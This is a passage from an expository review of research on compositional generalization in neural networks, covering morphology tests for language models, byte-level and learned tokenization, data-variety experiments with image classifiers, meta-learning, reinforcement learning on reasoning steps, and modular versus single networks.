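In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a root and a shuffled list of endings and asked for the correct word. The Turkish test had 1,049 words with one to seven endings, and a similar test used Finnish. A second version replaced the real root with an invented one and explained its meaning in the prompt.

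GPT-4 was the best of the models but scored far below native speakers. The gap in Turkish was 43 percentage points with real roots and 51 with invented ones, and in Finnish it was 41 and 49. GPT-4's accuracy fell almost to zero as the number of endings grew, while people's accuracy showed no consistent trend. The human scores come from only two speakers per language, who answered 60 or 70 questions, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

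Neither version tests held-out combinations alone. The real words may have appeared in the model's training data, and an invented root is a new value rather than a familiar one in a new place.

The tokenizer seemed a likely cause of the difficulty, since it seldom splits words at morpheme boundaries. To test this, Ismayilzada and colleagues gave GPT-4 the tokenizer's pieces of the correct Turkish word instead of its morphemes, and the results hardly changed. Giving the models the morphemes in the right order raised accuracy by up to 20 points, so much of the difficulty was in ordering them.

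Arabic is harder for any tokenizer because a root is not a continuous piece of the word. In "maktūb" (written), the vowel ū separates the last two consonants of k-t-b, the root for writing, so no way of cutting the word into consecutive pieces makes the root a unit. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) tested models on applying word patterns to real roots and to 20 invented ones.

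| Model | Tokens per word | Real roots | Invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| Allam | 1.24 | 66.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 26.2% | 10.0% |

GPT-4 did very well although its tokenizer cuts Arabic words into small fragments. Fanar and Allam were built for Arabic, and Fanar's tokenizer takes morphemes into account. Alakeel and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer that takes morphemes into account is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming new words.

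The results are stronger evidence that dividing text at morpheme boundaries is not necessary than that it is not sufficient. On formal Arabic text, at most 24% of any model's cuts, including Fanar's, fell on a morpheme boundary, so no model really received morphemes as its units. Alakeel and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in training data and in how well they follow instructions.

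Other evidence is mixed. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) describes work on linguistics puzzles in which marking morpheme boundaries helped models with complex words. But smaller units don't guarantee humanlike generalization. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested five small transformers on 15 invented verbs, and none extended an irregular pattern to them as people do. All of these models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

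### Letting the network choose the boundaries

A network can also start from bytes, the numbers that encode characters, and group them itself. In Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues' *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), a small language model first reads the text and gives each possible next byte v a probability p(v). A new group, called a patch, starts wherever the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

exceeds a threshold, which means that the next byte is hard to predict. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" is hard to predict and so is the "e" after it. The rest of the name is then easy, so "eorge R.R. Martin" becomes one patch.

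Patches save computation because the large main network runs once per patch instead of once per byte. But the same bytes can be divided differently in different contexts, because patch boundaries depend on how predictable each byte is from what came before. Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches grew longer in repetitive text such as multiple-choice questions. To limit this in their largest run, they reset the small model's context at each new line. Two patches with the same bytes can also get different codes, because the encoder uses bytes from before the patch.

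Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train the boundaries together with the rest of their network, H-Net. An encoder turns each byte into a vector, and two learned maps turn the vectors into q and k. The score for a boundary before byte t is

pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A boundary falls wherever the score is at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.6 gives a score of 0.2 and no boundary, while a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7 and a boundary.

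Gradient descent cannot gradually adjust a yes-or-no cut, so H-Net blends the output for an uncertain chunk with the output for the chunks before it. The network learns where to cut, but a penalty keeps the average chunk length near a value the designer chooses.

With one level of chunks, H-Net learned to cut English mostly at spaces. With two levels, it often joined words that belong together, like "such as" and "the backbone". Hwang and colleagues compared models with equal data and computation on seven ordinary benchmarks and on a corrupted version of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, with dropped letters, random capitals and similar changes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

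| Model | Ordinary benchmarks | Corrupted text |
|---|---|---|
| transformer with tokens | 55.5 | 32.3 |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces by rule | 57.1 | 39.8 |
| H-Net, one learned level | 56.2 | 38.6 |
| H-Net, two learned levels | 58.2 | 40.9 |

The model that cuts text at spaces by rule achieved most of the gain on corrupted text, so the gain seems to depend more on access to the bytes than on learned boundaries. Learned boundaries mattered more in Chinese, which is written without spaces. On a test of what pronouns refer to, the transformer scored 59.9%, the model that cuts by rule 62.9%, and the model with two learned levels 66.3%.

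The Byte Latent Transformer had similar results. Compared with a Llama 3 model trained on the same amount of data, it scored higher on ordinary benchmarks (61.1% against 60.0%), corrupted HellaSwag (64.3% against 56.9%) and spelling (99.9% against 1.1%), but lower on deleting a given word from a sentence (56.1% against 75.5%). These tests measure robustness and knowledge of letters, but they don't hold out combinations of familiar units, so they don't show whether learned chunks help with systematic generalization.

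### The same word with a different contribution

A word's contribution to a sentence could change even if every word always had the same token. "Kick" describes a movement in "kick the ball" but not in "kick the bucket", which means to die. In "Tom picks apples up", an example from Li's survey, "picks" and "up" together mean lifting, although "apples" separates them.

Some of this variation follows a rule. Even a single digit is constant only in form, because its value depends on its place. The digit 3 contributes 300 to 347 and 3 to 473. Numbers of up to nine digits involve only 90 pairs of digit and place, so training can cover every pair while covering very few of the billion numbers. A component that receives both the digit and its place then meets Li's condition that its inputs be familiar. Idioms follow no such rule. Nothing in "kick" or "bucket" predicts the meaning of "kick the bucket",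 so the network must learn the phrase as a unit.

Ambiguous words are an intermediate case. The verb can show whether "bat" means the animal, as in "the bat flew", or the object, as in "someone swung the bat". If one component uses "bat" and the verb together to determine the meaning, "the bat fluttered" may be a new input to it. The input is familiar only if an earlier component has given "fluttered" the same code as "flew". The invariant unit is then a category that the network has to learn, because no tokenizer can supply it.

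Some new combinations of familiar words are wrong. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but avoid "the asleep child". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with invented words and found that the models could make sense of new combinations but did not learn which ones to avoid. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that models can also generalize too little. People readily extended a pattern to new words based on form alone, while the models did so imperfectly and were consistently worse in passive sentences than in active ones.

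Treating words as invariant units is therefore safe in SCAN, whose designers gave each word one fixed use. In ordinary language, this is safe only for a component whose output depends on the word alone. Transformers can distinguish the two meanings of "bat" because they mix information about each word with information about its neighbours, but such mixing hindered recurrent networks on the jump task.

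## Single networks trained on more combinations

An ordinary network might learn to represent factors separately if its training data combined them in enough ways, so its designer might not need to add modules or a bottleneck. Some results point in this direction. More combinations of cars and viewpoints helped Madan and colleagues' shared networks, and more varied questions helped MAC, which has no built-in modules for the steps of a question.

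### Variety and quantity

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh test this with images that have two labelled factors, such as colour and shape. Each factor has n values, so the combinations form an n by n grid. Training covers k combinations for each value, or nk cells, and the test covers the rest. Changing n or k changes the variety of the data, while adding images to each cell changes only the quantity. The network is a ResNet-50 in which the two factors share every layer except the last.

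With n = 3 and k = 2, as in the introduction's grid of colours and shapes, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Accuracy usually fell far more for one factor than for the other. On coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%.

Training on four times as many images left a large gap between familiar and new combinations. But the main version of this experiment used k = 1, which makes the result less informative than it looks. If every blue figure is a rectangle and every green one a triangle, the two labels always change together, so the network can't learn from the data which output should follow colour and which should follow shape, however many images it receives. More images also didn't help in a fairer test, which used photographs of real objects with k = 2.

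Raising k improved accuracy on new combinations, and so did raising n while k stayed the same. The second result is surprising because, with k = 2, raising n from four to ten lowers the share of combinations in training from a half to a fifth. It also makes colour a better clue to shape, giving 2.3 bits of information about it instead of 1. A plausible explanation is that a network that must distinguish ten shapes needs more general features than one that must distinguish four.

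Even so, the networks needed a large part of the grid. On coloured digits, ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on new combinations after training on 40% of the grid, and 95.1% after training on 80%. On a set of invented shapes in 14 colours, it scored only 80.1% after training on 92% of the grid. A Vision Transformer scored 66.0% on the same shapes, and 57.3% with twice as many images. These scores are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best saved version of each network.

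### When the factors separate

To find out what variety changes inside a network, they examined the features just before the final layer. A code is linearly factored if the features of every combination are the sum of one vector for each factor value:

u(blue, triangle) = u(blue) + u(triangle).

They used R² to measure how closely the features fit such sums. They also trained a linear classifier on all combinations, including the held-out ones, to check whether the features contained the factors in any usable form. The results fell into three phases.

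| Share of combinations in training | Classifier trained on all combinations | Fit to sums | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 10% | under 80% | poor | chance |
| about 25% to 75% | about 100% | improving | 60–80% |
| above 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features contain both factors, but a classifier can identify the factors reliably only if it is trained on examples of all the combinations. In the last phase, the vectors for one factor are also nearly perpendicular to those for the other, so changing the colour hardly affects the features that indicate shape.

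The evidence that this structure improves accuracy is correlational. The fit to sums is calculated with the held-out combinations included, so a network that gives a blue triangle misleading features will tend to score badly on both fit and accuracy. Madan and colleagues' specialization scores have the same weakness.

### Two combinations for each value

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a code is already linearly factored, two training combinations per value can be enough to classify all the others. The introduction's grid shows why. Suppose one of the network's features has these average values for the six training combinations:

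| | rectangle | triangle | circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **blue** | 7 | held out | 4 |
| **green** | 4 | 6 | held out |
| **red** | held out | 7 | 2 |

Each entry is a contribution from the colour plus a contribution from the shape. Set blue's contribution to 0. The other contributions then follow one at a time:

1. The blue row gives 7 for "rectangle" and 4 for "circle".
2. The green rectangle gives 4 − 7 = −3 for "green".
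3. The green triangle gives 6 + 3 = 9 for "triangle".
4. The red triangle gives 7 − 9 = −2 for "red".

The red circle serves as a check, since −2 + 4 = 2. The held-out values must therefore be 0 + 9 = 9 for the blue triangle, −3 + 4 = 1 for the green circle and −2 + 7 = 5 for the red rectangle.

Starting with 4 for "blue" would raise every colour's contribution by 4 and lower every shape's by 4, so all the sums would stay the same. The published proof describes the 2n equations as having a unique solution, but they leave this shift undetermined. This is harmless because the shift cancels in every sum.

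One feature isn't enough to identify the colour, because the blue circle and the green rectangle both have the value 4. The theorem therefore assumes that the contributions together span 2n − 1 dimensions, or five here. A linear classifier can then identify the colour whatever the shape.

The arrangement of the training cells matters too. Suppose two of four colours occur only with two of four shapes, and the other two colours only with the other two shapes. Every value appears in two combinations, but the two blocks share no values. Each block has its own undetermined shift, so the training data don't fix the sums for combinations across blocks. The arrangement in the proof avoids this by linking all the values in a single loop.

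With 60 values per factor, 120 of the 3,600 combinations would be enough to use an additive code. But the theorem doesn't establish how many combinations a network needs to learn such a code, because it assumes that the code is already additive for the held-out combinations. The networks trained from scratch developed a strongly additive code only after training on more than three quarters of the grid.

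### How pretrained encoders score

The theorem is more useful for a pretrained encoder, which may already have an additive code from other data. Uselis and colleagues estimated each value's contribution from two combinations and used these estimates to classify the remaining combinations. On every main dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% on at least one factor. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. No encoder classified both factors perfectly on every dataset, so their codes were only partly additive.

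They also trained classifiers on the encoders' features using different shares of the grid. The table shows percentage accuracy on new combinations of the invented shapes and colours. The figure before the slash is for a linear classifier, and the one after it is for a small neural network.

| Encoder | 25% of grid | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
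| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| DINO ViT-Large | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Pretraining helped, but every encoder still needed varied combinations for the new task. These encoders date from 2024 or earlier, so current vision models may score higher.

### Larger families of tasks

A more optimistic result comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained plain fully connected networks on families of tasks, where each task combines up to K of M ingredients. In the main family, each ingredient is a matrix Θ, and the correct answer for an input x is

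Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …),

where the weights z specify the mixture and Ω is the same for every task. The network receives x and a code for the task, and the test uses held-out mixtures.

Generalization improved as the task families grew, even when the share of held-out tasks stayed the same. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also generalized better, although they had more capacity to memorize.

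Redhardt and colleagues then disguised the task codes. The table gives R² for a linear readout of the mixture from the code, for a linear readout of the mixture from a hidden layer, and for the network's performance on held-out tasks.

| Task code | Mixture read from code | Mixture read from hidden layer | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of the weights | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
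| weights scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| weights with shuffled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| examples of the task only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last three codes are entangled, yet the network separated the ingredients well enough for a linear readout to recover them. This is the strongest evidence here that a single network can separate ingredients itself. The comparison with images is imperfect because these tasks had only 16 ingredients and the network trained on an unlimited stream of new inputs.

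They also prove that a network can approximate any such family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, whereas memorizing every mixture would take exponentially many. A compact solution therefore exists, but training isn't guaranteed to find it. The training tasks must include every ingredient, and no group of ingredients may appear only with each other. The second requirement rules out the two-block grid described above.

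These networks needed a much smaller share of the combinations than the image classifiers did, perhaps because the absolute number of combinations matters more than the share. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) supports this explanation. A robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and it always trained on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded at 85.1% of the new commands when 180 were possible, but at 29% when 48 were possible.

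More training data can still help on some tasks. *-CFQ* (2020) found that it kept improving the translation of questions into database queries, even when the test required new combinations, although these combinations remained difficult at every training size.

### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni's 2023 method, meta-learning for compositionality, varies the languages as well as the sentences. For instance, if "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means "three times" in one invented language, "fep blicket" means three blue discs. One colour word appears only on its own, and the network must use it in a longer phrase, much as in SCAN's jump task. The network's weights stay fixed while it does this.

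Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni described as perfectly systematic. They kept the same language rules and example phrases but tried 100 other test phrases, with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. Its accuracy on one phrase was 62.1% when the held-out colour was green and 16.1% when it was yellow, although the choice of colour should make no difference. Shuffling the order of the examples raised both figures but left a large gap between them.

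The network also failed on rules slightly outside its training range. Its training included rules that repeat a disc two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. It could not even copy the answer when the examples contained it.

In new training runs, Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network depended heavily on the mix of rules. When they left four-repetition rules out of training, the network was unreliable on them, even though it had learned rules with three and five. When they made all lengths from two to eight equally common, it had trouble generalizing at all, so more even coverage isn't always better. They expect people to manage these variations easily but did not test any people.

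### Steps of reasoning in language models

Language models can write out intermediate steps, which gives training another way to teach reusable parts. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two stages of such training in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own solutions and gets a reward for a correct final answer.

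The tasks apply functions to a string of letters and use the result of one step as the input to another. There are 24 functions and ten ways of passing results between steps. Kong and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on sequences of three functions, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning with the same number of training steps.

| Further training | Accuracy on new sequences of four functions |
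|---|---|
| none | 4.8% |
| reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| reinforcement learning on sequences of three | 42.6% |

Practising the parts separately helped much less than practising them together. Some of the difference may come from length, since three steps are closer to four than one is. But another experiment supports the same conclusion. The team removed eight functions from reinforcement learning and then put them back, either alone or within sequences. Putting them back within sequences restored most of the accuracy on longer sequences, but putting them back alone did little.

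Reinforcement learning helped most on new sequences when it trained on sequences that fine-tuning hadn't used. But fine-tuning still had to introduce all the functions. When it left out four functions, final accuracy on new three-step sequences fell from 55% to 36%, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed above 95%.

Kong and colleagues explain these results with a condition similar to Li's. A whole sequence can be new, but the model must have seen a compatible choice in training at each point where the parts meet. Worked solutions alone may not reveal the separate parts, because certain steps always occur together in them. Reinforcement learning lets the model try the steps in other arrangements, but the model must sometimes produce a useful arrangement by itself and get a reward for it.

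The evidence from ordinary reasoning is less direct. On 643 mathematics problems, a version of the small model Qwen3-4B trained for reasoning used a wider variety of short sequences of steps than the standard version. This fits the explanation, but the variety could have come from something other than recombining reusable parts.

### When a new combination is not really new

Some new sequences of operations have the same overall effect as familiar ones. Pruthi and colleagues studied small transformers that relied on such equivalent sequences. They argue in their November 2026 paper that many positive results for models trained only on final answers may come from this overlap between training and test.

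In an experiment that varied the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training, accuracy rose from about 0% when none had one to roughly 80% when all did. The table shows how this result changes with the share of inputs on which two sequences must give the same answer to count as equivalent.

| Required agreement | Accuracy, no equivalents in training | Accuracy, all test sequences have equivalents |
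|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Under the 95% requirement, supposedly new sequences can still agree with familiar ones on most inputs, so the model looks capable of recombination. The 1% rule removes this help, but it also groups sequences that rarely agree, which may make the test harder in other ways. The argument is stronger because the same models failed completely on random one-to-one tables, which had no equivalents.

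The effect also appeared when Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a 2024 model, to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy improved substantially when training included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The team acknowledges that they could not control every other difference between real programs.

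They propose calling a test sequence new only if its overall effect is new. The tests with colours and shapes already meet this standard, because no training picture had the labels "blue" and "triangle" together. The warning therefore applies mainly to tests with sequences of operations.

### What current models can do

The strongest general-purpose models of December 2026 are far more capable than any network in these experiments. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Writing a new program or proof requires arranging familiar operations in new ways, so these models can recombine what they have learned, even though no designer gave each factor its own network.

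Current models' success doesn't show how they would do on strictly held-out combinations, which outsiders can't identify without knowing the training data. The models can also write out steps, run programs and check their answers, which may turn one unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. This is a real ability, but it differs from naming an unfamiliar combination in a single pass. The failures of small networks and older encoders don't show that current models would fail the same tests.

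### The cost of data and the cost of modules

The case for modules rests largely on how much data a single network needs. In the theory of Boopathy and colleagues, this amount grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, m, because they assume that a task has about Ω^(2m) free parameters, where Ω is a constant greater than 1. If Ω were 2, going from five dimensions to ten would raise the number of parameters from 1,024 to about a million.

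Matching modules avoid this growth because each receives only a few dimensions, b, so the difficulty depends on b instead of m. The theory assumes that the task is a sum of parts that each depend on only b dimensions.

Ordinary training didn't produce this advantage. On a task made of sine waves, modular networks that started from random weights did worse than single networks. Boopathy and colleagues' learning rule therefore first looks for the input directions along which the modules can fit the data with the smallest weights. With this step, modular networks did better than both single networks and modular networks that started from random weights, and nearly as well as networks that were given the correct directions. They also recognized new combinations of classes when several photographs were presented together. In practice, the number of examples needed still grew with m, because the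 modules became harder to train.

Exponential growth isn't inevitable for single networks either, since they can sometimes exploit hidden factors. Arnal, Berenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Hidden Factorial Structure*, compare the number of examples needed with and without such factors. Take four input factors and four output factors, each with ten values, where each output factor depends on one input factor. Apart from constants and the desired accuracy, a learner that assumes no structure needs

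10⁴ × 10⁴ = 100 million

examples. If the learner can exploit the factors, the corresponding measure is

4² × (ln 4 + 10 × 10) ≈ 1,600.

The learner doesn't have to know the factors in advance, and ordinary networks did learn more efficiently when the data had this structure. But the calculation assumes that all input combinations are equally common in training, so it applies to faster learning and not to generalization to combinations left out of training.

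Whether training on more combinations helps with held-out ones again depends on the form of the input. Arnal and colleagues point out that if a network learns a separate embedding for every whole input, the embedding of an unseen input never changes from its random starting values, so training on other combinations can't help. If the embedding is instead a sum of embeddings for the input's parts, the network can learn those parts from other combinations.

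Uselis and colleagues tested only two factors at a time, so it is uncertain how many training combinations a network would need to cover more. With ten factors of ten values each, three quarters of the grid would be 7.5 billion combinations. A finished additive code has only 10 × 9 + 1 = 91 independent contributions to determine, so 91 well-chosen combinations could be enough. Redhardt and colleagues' results suggest that a network can learn such a code from far fewer than 7.5 billion combinations, but no one has measured how many it would need for images with ten factors.

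Modules can reduce the need for this data only if someone knows, or can discover, how to divide the task. Deliberately collecting varied data requires some of the same knowledge. To add the missing green circles and red rectangles to a dataset, someone must recognize that colour and shape are the factors to vary.
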